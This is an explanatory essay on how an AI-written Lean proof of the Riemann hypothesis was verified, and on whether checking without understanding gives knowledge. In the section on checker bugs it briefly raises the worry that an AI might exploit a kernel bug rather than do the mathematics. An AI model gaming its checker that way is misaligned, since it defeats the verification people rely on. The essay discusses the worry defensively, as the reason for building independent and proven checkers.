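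People sometimes understand why a theorem is true even when its Lean proof is huge. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, so specialists had understood the argument for about thirty years before a machine checked it, whereas for the Riemann hypothesis the Lean code came first.

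### How Lean checks a proof

Checking a proof in Lean is a much stricter test than asking a second AI whether the proof looks convincing. As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, each step has to follow logically from definitions, assumptions and earlier results already in the system.

The steps of a proof in Lean can be very small. Lean defines addition of natural numbers by two rules: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* + (*m* + 1) is (*n* + *m*) + 1. The first rule gives 5 + 0 = 5, but neither rule directly covers 0 + *n*, so even the fact that 0 + *n* is *n* needs a proof. The proof starts with 0 + 0, which is 0 by the first rule. Now suppose that 0 + *k* is *k* for some number *k*. Then 0 + (*k* + 1) is (0 + *k*) + 1 by the second rule, which is *k* + 1 by the assumption. The claim therefore holds for 0, and whenever it holds for one number it holds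 for the next, so it holds for every natural number.

People rarely write out steps like these. They type commands that tell Lean to simplify an expression or look for a suitable argument, and Lean expands each command into a full list of steps. These steps then go to the *kernel*, which Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* as a small trusted component that has to check every proof. The kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

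The kernel checks a proof the same way wherever it came from. Claude might have found this one through some deep insight or after thousands of failed attempts. So mathematicians who accepted the proof had to trust the checking, but not Claude.

### Four tests for a proof that nobody has read

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained what people should establish before they believe a theorem because "the proof is checked in Lean". His advice appeared on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It comes down to four tests:

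1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not some other one.
4. Independent checkers accept the proof.

On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified that Alpöge's proof passes all four. They gave their reasons in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

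A person still has to read the formal statement, because Lean can't check whether it means what mathematicians intended. Buzzard gives two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Nobody could prove it, and a reader who didn't notice the zero might start to doubt Fermat's Last Theorem itself.

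Sometimes the code states a true theorem that isn't the one people care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of the 290 results that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have believed that a machine had checked the proof of the conjecture.

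Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. Buzzard mentions a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the theorem's formal statement, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it.

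This is reasonable up to a point. A mistake in a definition often makes a true theorem false, as in the Fermat example, and then Lean will not accept any proof of it. But a mistake can also make a theorem too easy to prove. If someone mistyped the condition on *n* so that no number could meet it, Lean would accept a very short proof of "Fermat's Last Theorem", because there would be no cases to prove.

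The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to state. Mathlib already had a one-line definition, which experts in Lean and in number theory had examined. Under this definition, every complex number *s* for which ζ(*s*) is zero must have real part 1/2, unless *s* is 1, where the original function has no value, or a trivial zero, which is a number of the form −2(*n* + 1) for a natural number *n*. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so the "+ 1" is needed to make the trivial zeros start at −2.

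Compiling means running Lean on all the code so that it carries out the commands and produces the full proof. Most projects need no special equipment for this, but when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Within a day of Alpöge's announcement, dozens of people had compiled the Riemann code without errors, and they all got the same file of raw proof steps.

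Code that runs to 17 million lines can compile and still contain a trick or a mistake. An author might have redefined a familiar term or assumed the result. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, with a blank in place of the proof. Two independent programs compared this file with what Alpöge's code proves and found that the statements matched.

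Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked what the proof assumes. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists only three axioms, all standard in Lean. Roughly, one lets mathematicians treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, another lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets them treat objects as the same if they are equivalent in some chosen respect. Sutherland also confirmed that his copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had changed its definition of the zeta function.

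For the last test, he ran the proof through several checkers. These were the results late on the evening of 20 November:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel, replaying each module | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda, a separately written kernel | Accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted the whole proof in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, going module by module | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only after he raised a limit on the number of steps |
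| con-leche and con-ron, in the versions supplied with Lean | Stopped without a verdict, because they couldn't handle one construction in the proof |
| Lean's own kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |

By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had reported that Lean's kernel and con-ron also accepted the exported proof. The export was a plain list of proof steps, so any harmful code hidden in the original files couldn't have interfered with the checkers.

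### Bugs in the checkers

Using so many programs on one proof is worthwhile because a single bug can make every statement provable. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If a bug led the kernel to accept that 0 = 1, someone could use it to prove the Riemann hypothesis in a few more steps, and then prove in the same way that the hypothesis is false.

For many years, people had found very few bugs of this kind in Lean. According to Breitner, who works on Lean, AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026. They were also writing more and longer proofs, so some people wondered whether an AI might look for a bug to exploit instead of doing the mathematics. That summer, people found a spate of bugs in Lean's kernel, its other checkers and other proof assistants. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two reports on the kernel bugs from August.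 Breitner has never seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to, but an exploit would be hard to notice in 17 million lines that nobody has read.

One response was to write more checkers, since two programs by different people probably won't contain the same mistake. Lean's developers now keep a collection of 36. Breitner wanted something stronger, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. At the end of July, he explained an early version of the idea to Claude. He gave up on that version after a few weeks, but by mid-October Lean came with con-leche, a checker that Claude had written and proved reliable under his close supervision.

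The proof about con-leche uses set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. It shows that for any collection of theorems con-leche accepts, there are sets that make all the theorems true. No sets make 0 = 1 true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it unless set theory itself contains a contradiction.

This rules out mistakes in the design of con-leche, but de Moura warns that the program could still go wrong because of a bug in the software that turns its code into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The tools for the two languages are unlikely to have the same bug.

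A sceptic could still object that these checks are partly circular. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable, but con-leche exists because people had found bugs in that kernel. Claude also helped to produce the Riemann proof, wrote con-leche, and ran Sutherland's checks for him.

These worries are less serious because nanoda and Lean's own kernel, which are both older than con-leche, also accepted the proof. Sutherland published the files and instructions, so anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks without Claude. The proof could be wrong only if several different programs all accepted the same false step. That is possible, but it seems far less likely than a human referee overlooking an error in a long paper.

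### What people knew on 21 November

By the evening of 21 November, people who had followed the checks knew quite a lot about the result:

- The Riemann hypothesis is true.
- So is a more general version of it, about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, which the same code also proves.
- Both follow from Lean's standard axioms, with no unproved conjecture among the assumptions.

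But hardly anyone could have answered these questions:

- Which ideas make the proof work?
- Which of the 17 million lines does it really need?
- Where would the argument break down if one of its ingredients were missing?
- Would the same method solve other open problems?

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard from a 24 November report in *The Register*: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Most mathematicians, like Ruth, couldn't yet give even a one-line reason, so they lacked both knowledge and understanding of why the theorem was true.

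Alpöge knew more than most about where the proof came from and how part of it worked. In his note, he traces an early stage to an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used on a similar problem about curves, and says that adapting it to whole numbers requires carefully managing a long chain of constructions. But he also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he later said he couldn't produce anything readable. Within days, other people had started to shorten and explain the proof.

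Being able to read an argument doesn't make it correct, though some people may doubt that code nobody can follow deserves the name "proof". On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, also became public. McBurnett reports that about ninety people, helped by AI agents, translated it into Lean and found 293 statements false as printed. They also showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so it assumes what it is supposed to prove.

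### Testing the outcome

People can sometimes check an answer directly, without checking an argument for it. If someone asks an AI for the prime factors of 8,051 and it answers 83 and 97, she can multiply them and see that it's right. She doesn't need to know how the AI found them, or even whether it guessed.

This is much harder with a claim about infinitely many cases. Before 2026, mathematicians had calculated more than twelve trillion zeros of the zeta function, and all of them were on the line. Many took this as evidence for the hypothesis but not as proof, with good reason. The logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes below every number anyone has checked directly, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it sometimes underestimates. The first time is probably near 10³¹⁶, which is far too large to reach by counting primes.

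So testing cases could have refuted the Riemann hypothesis but could never have established it. Outside mathematics, people rarely expect that kind of certainty. A trial of only a few thousand patients can give doctors excellent evidence that a drug works, even if nobody knows how.

### Relying on a track record

People often rely on a source because it has usually been right before, as they do with a calculator. This is the easiest way to confirm a conclusion, because nobody has to examine the conclusion itself. But the source must have been right about the same kind of question.

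Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) gives some figures as grounds for doubting AI mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. That is a bad record for originality but little evidence about correctness, since an old solution can still be right. OpenAI also withdrew three of its 722 papers within a day because of a sign error. That is a low error rate, but it counts only the errors people had found so far, in papers that few people can have read closely.

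A track record also has to come from similar cases. When Alpöge made his announcement, the most relevant record was a long series of failed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, including Claude's attempt that summer. Anyone who went by that record alone would have bet against him. The Lean check made that record irrelevant because it examined the proof itself.

### A predicted protein

In science, people often combine outcome tests with a track record. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, usually within minutes or hours.

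Biologists tested AlphaFold in a contest called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published, and compare each team's predictions with the measurements. In 2021, John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* that AlphaFold's typical error in the 2020 contest was about one ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

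These tests checked the outcome and didn't require anyone to follow the program's calculations. Most proteins, though, have no measured structure to compare with the prediction. DeepMind and its partners have published more than 200 million predicted structures, while experimenters have determined roughly a quarter of a million. A biologist who looks up a prediction that no experiment has checked is relying on AlphaFold's record and the program's confidence score for each part of the structure.

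That record is good, but not good enough for every purpose. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data. Even among the predictions with the highest confidence scores, errors were about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about one in ten predictions was too inaccurate for detailed work such as designing drugs. A student who wants a rough idea of a protein's shape can probably rely on the prediction, but a company about to spend millions on a drug should measure the shape first.

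If the measurement agrees with the prediction, the company's chemists know the shape of the protein. They may have no idea why the chain folds that way, or how it would fold with a few different amino acids. But they can use the shape to explain other things, such as why one drug fits into the protein and a very similar one doesn't.

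## Does confirming a conclusion without following the argument give knowledge?

By the evening of 21 November 2026, it seemed natural to say that mathematicians knew the Riemann hypothesis was true. But nearly all of them believed it because they had reasons to trust software, and someone might object that such reasons give only a justified belief, like the traveller's belief about her cancelled train. Philosophers have disagreed about cases like this since 1976, when two mathematicians used a computer to prove the four colour theorem and nobody could check the whole proof by hand.

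### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem is the result that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that regions with a common border never have the same colour. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since the middle of the nineteenth century. According to *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, they accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof as decisive for a decade, until counterexamples showed the limits of his method.

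Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and picked one with as few regions as possible. Any smaller map can then be coloured with four. If the chosen map contained a region with three neighbours, you could shrink that region to a point, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and put the region back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for it, so the map wouldn't need five colours after all. Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions *reducible* if, like this one, it can't occur in a smallest five-colour map. Kempe correctly showed that such a map would have to contain a region with two, three, four or five sides. His mistake was in the argument that a five-sided region is reducible.

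Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a much longer list of larger arrangements. They showed that a smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them, and used a computer to check that they are all reducible, so no such map exists. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, report 1,834 cases and a running time of over a month. As *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) points out, people had already identified the cases, and the computer only applied ordinary mathematical reasoning to each.

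### Thermometers and memories

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this proof made mathematics partly empirical. Nobody can read all of it, so anyone who accepts the theorem also has to accept that carefully written programs reliably produce true outputs. People can learn that only from experience, as they learn that a telescope is accurate. Tymoczko accepted that people know the theorem but denied that they know it *a priori*, by reasoning alone. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, makes a similar comparison after the Riemann proof, saying that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one" and that AI is changing this.

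Tyler Burge replied in 1998 by comparing computers to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof can use a minor result she remembers proving that morning without testing her memory or including a premise about its reliability in her paper. Burge says she is entitled to believe what she seems to remember unless she has reason to doubt it. He calls memory a *rational resource*, meaning something people rely on in the course of reasoning. A thermometer isn't one, because trusting it goes beyond reasoning.

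Burge thinks Appel and Haken's computer was more like memory than like a thermometer. It went through the cases as they would have, only faster, and they could in principle have said at any moment which case it was on and what it was doing. He thinks they could therefore accept its output a priori, without first gathering evidence that computers are reliable. Duede and Davey, who agree with Burge, say the tests people had run on the machine showed that it could do Appel and Haken's reasoning for them, but the reason to believe the theorem is that reasoning and not the tests.

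Burge contrasts the computer with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If she has always been right before, people have good evidence that she is right again, but they can't treat her reasoning as an extension of their own. Duede and Davey think today's AI models are like the genius. They imagine a neural network that has learned from examples to recognise the cases where four colours are enough, and has never made a mistake. They argue that if it approved all of Appel and Haken's cases, people would have strong evidence for the theorem but no mathematical knowledge of it. But if an AI writes out its proof step by step, a simple checker can go through it as a person would. The checker's verdict then gives people a priori knowledge, even if they can't follow the AI or the proof.

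One weakness of the comparison with memory is that people can reason without a computer and can test one before relying on it. They can't reason at all without memory, so if they needed evidence that it works before using it, they could never start. Burge's entitlement also lasts only as long as a person has no reason to suspect a fault. After the kernel bugs of summer 2026, a mathematician who accepted the Riemann proof needed some evidence that it hadn't exploited a similar bug, so she looks more like Tymoczko's astronomer.

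Duede and Davey could answer that this evidence only removes a doubt and doesn't become her reason for believing the hypothesis. It isn't clear who is right. But Tymoczko and Burge both think a computer can give people knowledge, and they disagree only about what kind.

### Opacity

Burge's argument depends on people knowing what the computer is doing. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *opaque* to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all the parts of it that matter for whether to believe its result. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) explains that the steps may be out of her reach, perhaps because the computer discards them as it goes, or she may have every step but no time to check them all. A process can also be opaque to one person and not to another. An engineer who understands every circuit in a computer can account for each step of a program that prints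 "hello world", but most people can't. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible for anyone to know all the relevant parts.

The Riemann proof is opaque because of its length, even though all the code is public. How Claude found the proof is even harder to follow, because people can look up every number inside a neural network without being able to tell what method it uses. A proof checker is much easier to understand, because people know the rules it applies and can read its code, though they can't follow every step it takes on a long proof. This is why Duede and Davey can call Appel and Haken's program transparent even though it was opaque by Humphreys's definition.

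### Judging a process by its reliability

Durán and Formanek think people can be justified in believing a computational result they haven't checked step by step if the process that produced it is reliable, a view they call *computational reliabilism*. If justification required checking every step, people wouldn't be justified in believing most results of computational science. The view comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares this to an espresso machine, where a good cup makes another good one likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

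Goldman doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists spend a lot of effort testing their methods and should be able to say why the tests are good ones. They name four sources of reliability for computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification shows that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements.
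- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree.
- **Past successes and failures.** Methods that work tend to survive, and competent programmers avoid the ones that have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this a weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts these *reliability indicators* into three groups. The first concerns the program's technical performance, the second its connection to established science, and the third how other people respond to its results, such as by debating them or trying to replicate them.

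Durán uses a notorious example to show why good performance isn't enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it did no better than guessing, so the original network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still denies that the network justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used nothing that researchers know about either.

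Durán illustrates scrutiny by other people with BenevolentAI, an AI system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Although the system drew on a great deal of established biology, other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm some patients, especially those with poor immune systems. The team that suggested the drug largely accepted this, and later laboratory tests supported the team's view of it.

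The Riemann proof does well on all three groups of indicators, though each has a weak point:

| Indicators | Evidence for the proof on 21 November | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Several separately written checkers accepted it, and two of them came with proofs of their own reliability | People had found bugs in such checkers that summer |
| Established science | Experts had vetted the formal statement, and the code used only standard axioms | No expert could say which ideas made the proof work |
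| Scrutiny by other people | Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file | They had had only a day |

Durán admits that he has no rule for weighing indicators against each other. That isn't much of a problem here, because the weak point in the middle row concerns understanding more than reliability, and the checkers' agreement greatly reduces the worry about bugs.

These indicators are evidence about the checkers, not about Claude, which had failed to prove the hypothesis that summer. Checking can make up for an unreliable author, but only if it is very good. Suppose that one in a thousand attempted proofs of famous conjectures is correct, and that a checker accepts all the correct ones but also accepts one in a thousand faulty ones. Out of a million attempts, it will accept 1,000 correct proofs and 999 faulty ones, so a proof it accepts is about as likely to be faulty as correct.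 A second checker that makes mistakes just as often, but independently of the first, would cut the 999 to about one. (These figures are invented, and real checkers are probably far better.) So it isn't enough for a checker to be right "most of the time", which is all that Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm requires.

### Who checks the checkers?

Different checkers may not be fully independent, because they can run on the same software and hardware. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, describe faults at several levels. In the early 2010s, a bug in the kernel of Coq, another proof assistant, briefly let people certify false theorems. Intel's 1994 Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a tampered compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, can corrupt a program whose code is sound. Yu and Jia conclude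 that people who rely on verifiers they can't fully verify have only a precarious hold on the result. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of reliable processes ends.

But a mathematician working with pencil and paper can't prove that her own brain is reliable either. Experts believed Kempe's faulty proof for a decade, and human referees sometimes have to give up. Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* recounts that Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 of Johannes Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of 12 referees said they were 99 per cent certain that it was correct but couldn't check all the computer calculations. Hales then led a project to write the proof for a proof assistant, which took about half a million lines of code. If knowing a theorem required proving every step that supports it, hardly anybody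 would know any theorem with a long proof, which seems a good reason to reject the requirement.

### Being right by luck

High reliability may not be enough for knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets has excellent grounds for believing that hers will lose, but most philosophers deny that she knows it before the draw. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that beliefs based on a reliable AI model can fall short of knowledge in a similar way, or as beliefs in Gettier cases do. It suggests a further condition, *safety*, which roughly means that the person couldn't easily have been wrong.

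The people who followed the checks on the Riemann proof seem to meet this condition. If the proof had contained a false step, at least one of the checkers would almost certainly have rejected it. So these people know that the hypothesis is true, which is more than having a justified belief that it is.

Someone who believes every theorem that comes with Lean code is in a worse position. The code sometimes doesn't state the paper's main theorem, as in some of OpenAI's October papers, so she could easily believe something that no machine had checked. If she believed the Riemann hypothesis because it came with Lean code, she might be right, but she probably wouldn't know it. A newspaper reader who has never heard of Lean can be in a better position if her newspaper relies on people who examined the checks.

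### Questions without an answer key

People usually measure a source's reliability by comparing its answers with the correct ones. The most serious objection to computational reliabilism is that they can't do this for some new kinds of question, because nobody knows the correct answers.

This is less of a problem for proof checkers than it seems. Lean applies the same rules to number theory as to any other branch of mathematics, so people can test a checker on old proofs, or on faulty ones written to fool it. They can also prove something about all its future verdicts, as Breitner and Claude did for con-leche. Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was therefore the same kind of task as checking earlier proofs, even though the question was new for mathematicians.

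An AI that gives an answer without a proof is harder to assess. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what should happen when a doctor and an AI system disagree about a diagnosis. Computational reliabilism seems to imply that people should believe whichever is more reliable, but it is hard to establish which one is. Often the only way to check a diagnosis is to compare it with other doctors' opinions, so a system that sees something they all miss will appear to be wrong.

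Durán's example of IBM's Watson for Oncology runs into this difficulty. The system did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm can be reliable in one place and not in another. Watson may well have been unreliable in those two countries, but the disagreement alone doesn't show whether Watson or the doctors were wrong. To find out, someone would have to track how the patients did.

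People can sometimes get round the problem by asking an AI questions whose answers will arrive later, as the organisers of the protein contest do. This doesn't help if the answers never arrive, or if the questions people care about differ too much from the ones they can test. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the more modest claim that a reliable process gives people "defeasible reasons" (reasons that later evidence could overturn) to use its outputs in action and further deliberation. This is easier to accept, but a person can have such a reason without knowing that the output is true.

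### Is it a proof if nobody can follow it?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object to the Riemann proof on other grounds. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. Mathematicians value proofs, they say, because proofs give people reasons to believe a theorem that don't rest on testimony. Mathematicians often trust each other's results, especially outside their own fields, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. A proof can only give people such reasons if they can grasp its ideas and pass them on, and nobody could do either with Alpöge's code when he released it.

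De Toffoli and Duede want a proof to give people direct reasons for a theorem, whereas a checker's verdict gives them reasons for trust. The difference is real, but "in principle" is ambiguous. If it means that a person with unlimited time could check each step, the Riemann code qualifies. If it means that someone could do so within a working life, the classification of finite simple groups hardly qualifies, since the printed proof runs to roughly ten thousand pages. De Toffoli and Duede need to base the distinction on intelligibility. Experts can explain the main ideas of the classification to each other, but in November nobody could do that for most of the Riemann proof.

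On what philosophers call the *standard view*, a proof doesn't have to be intelligible. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement *B* that follows from two earlier ones, *A* and "if *A* then *B*". Published proofs look nothing like this, and Nesterov calls the idea that mathematicians work to Hilbert's standard a "convenient lie". Defenders of the standard view reply that a published proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Jeremy Avigad holds a version of this view, and Jody Azzouni says that an ordinary proof works by convincing readers that a formal one exists. By this standard, the Riemann code is as good as a proof can be.

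In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) think this is backwards. They see formal logic as a mathematical model of how mathematicians reason, much as Newton's theory is a model of how planets move. Mercury's orbit doesn't quite fit Newton's theory, and we treat the mismatch as a fault in the theory. Likewise, they argue, if mathematicians came to accept an argument that no formal system could express, logicians would look for a better system.

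They also argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have *epistemic value*, meaning that it does for mathematicians what proofs are supposed to do. Correctness isn't sufficient because a correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, or may be impossible to understand. They quote the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the fuss over the four-colour theorem showed "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

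Weatherall and Wolfson point to productive mistakes to show that correctness isn't necessary. In 1895, Henri Poincaré published an error-filled paper that founded the field now called algebraic topology. One false claim in his early work on the subject led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which occupied mathematicians for about a century and led to several Fields Medals. But Weatherall and Wolfson accept that a faulty proof can't by itself justify belief in a theorem. Poincaré's mistakes were valuable because people later learned from them, but they gave nobody knowledge of the claims he got wrong.

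So their argument is mostly about what makes proofs valuable, and a defender of the standard view could accept much of it. They also say that a formal proof of a theorem doesn't generally justify mathematicians in believing it, and that formalizing a disputed argument almost never settles the dispute. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit these claims, though they may be true of most mathematics up to now. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof because of the formal checks, while still looking forward to an explanation of its ideas.

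Whether the code counts as a "proof" is therefore a separate question from whether people know that the hypothesis is true. Duede argued with Davey in 2024 that a transparent checker can give people a priori knowledge of a theorem from a proof too long for anyone to read. He now says, with De Toffoli, that proofs have to be intelligible. He can hold both views if he allows that people can know a theorem without having a proof of it in this stricter sense.

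Kempe's readers, by contrast, could follow his argument and explain it to each other, and its conclusion was true. Since a respectable journal had published the argument and experts had found nothing wrong with it, the readers were probably justified in believing the conclusion. But they didn't know that four colours are enough, because the argument contained a mistake and they were right only by luck.

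## What is missing when a conclusion is known but not understood?

Most mathematicians in November 2026 were in the opposite position to Kempe's readers, since they knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true but couldn't say why. It's natural to think they were missing something, either because understanding is good in itself or because it is useful. The difference matters because if understanding is valuable only for its uses, a capable AI might provide all the same benefits, and then people would lose nothing by not understanding.

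### Is understanding good in itself?

Pritchard says that "we would surely rather understand than merely know". *The Value of Understanding* (Grimm 2011) points out that testing this claim requires a fair comparison. Understanding why a feather fell to the left isn't obviously worth more than knowing that God exists, if God does exist. It is fairer to compare understanding why a house burned down with knowing that it burned down because of faulty wiring.

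Pritchard argues that achievements are worth having for their own sake, and that understanding is always an achievement while knowledge often isn't. Suppose a visitor to Chicago asks a local where the Sears Tower is. Once told, she knows where it is, but the local deserves nearly all the credit. Pritchard thinks nobody can give someone else understanding this way.

Grimm doubts this is always so. If the fire chief tells a homeowner about the wiring, the homeowner may come to understand why his house burned down. But he would have believed the chief just as readily if the chief had wrongly blamed a cigarette, so the chief deserves most of the credit for the homeowner's having the true explanation. Pritchard could reply that the homeowner still deserves credit for making sense of what he heard. But sometimes a teacher deserves most of the credit even for that, as when Socrates leads an enslaved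 boy through a geometrical proof in Plato's *Meno*.

Some understanding is also too easy to count as an achievement. Someone who sees a knee knock over an inkwell understands at once why the ink spilled. A detective who works out after months who committed a murder has learned only a fact, but she has achieved much more than the person who saw the ink spill. So Pritchard's argument doesn't show that understanding is always worth more than the matching knowledge. It may still explain why people admire understanding that is hard to get, and any understanding of the Riemann proof would be hard to get.

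Kvanvig also thinks that achievements matter, especially making sense of a whole subject. On a view Grimm draws from Kvanvig's work, understanding is valuable because it satisfies people's natural desire to make sense of things and so brings their inquiries to a proper end. But an astrologer can feel that she has made sense of everything when she ought to keep looking. People want to make sense of the world as it is, and feeling that they have doesn't guarantee it.

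Grimm himself suggests that someone who understands has a mind that reflects the world more deeply. A student can accept Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, on her teacher's word. If she understands it, she also sees that doubling the force on a cart doubles its acceleration, and that doubling the cart's mass halves it. Her thoughts then depend on one another in the same way as the things she is thinking about. Grimm contrasts her with a character in a Lewis Carroll story, the Tortoise, who grants that the conclusion of an argument must follow from its premises but never sees that it does.

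This argument seems better than the argument from achievement because it doesn't depend on how easily the student learned the law or who taught her. But it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think a deeper grasp of the world is worth having for its own sake. Grimm himself is more confident that people value understanding because it helps them predict and control things.

### What mathematicians say they lose

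Many mathematicians think understanding is the point of their work. William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians make progress by advancing human understanding of mathematics, and don't really want a collection of answers. People have often quoted his essay since AI began to solve famous problems.

They often leave out why Thurston wrote it, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised mathematicians who announce results without full proofs. One of their examples was Thurston's work on three-dimensional shapes, which they called a "grand insight" with "insufficient hints" of a proof. Thurston was defending understanding that came before a written proof, whereas with the Riemann code the complete proof came first. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that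 Thurston was an unusually powerful mathematician and should be careful not to assume that others could manage with informal explanations. Even if understanding is the aim, most people may need rigorous proofs to reach it safely.

The question became urgent on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that about ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It consisted of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and nobody had publicly claimed to have read all the text.

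Three days later, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, people could rarely solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was a good sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the argument, often for years, until it was fit for a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies are producing solutions too fast for any of this to happen.

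Within five days, more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains replies from two mathematicians with reservations. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is what matters, but he says it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing papers when universities and journals have for decades rewarded people for doing so.

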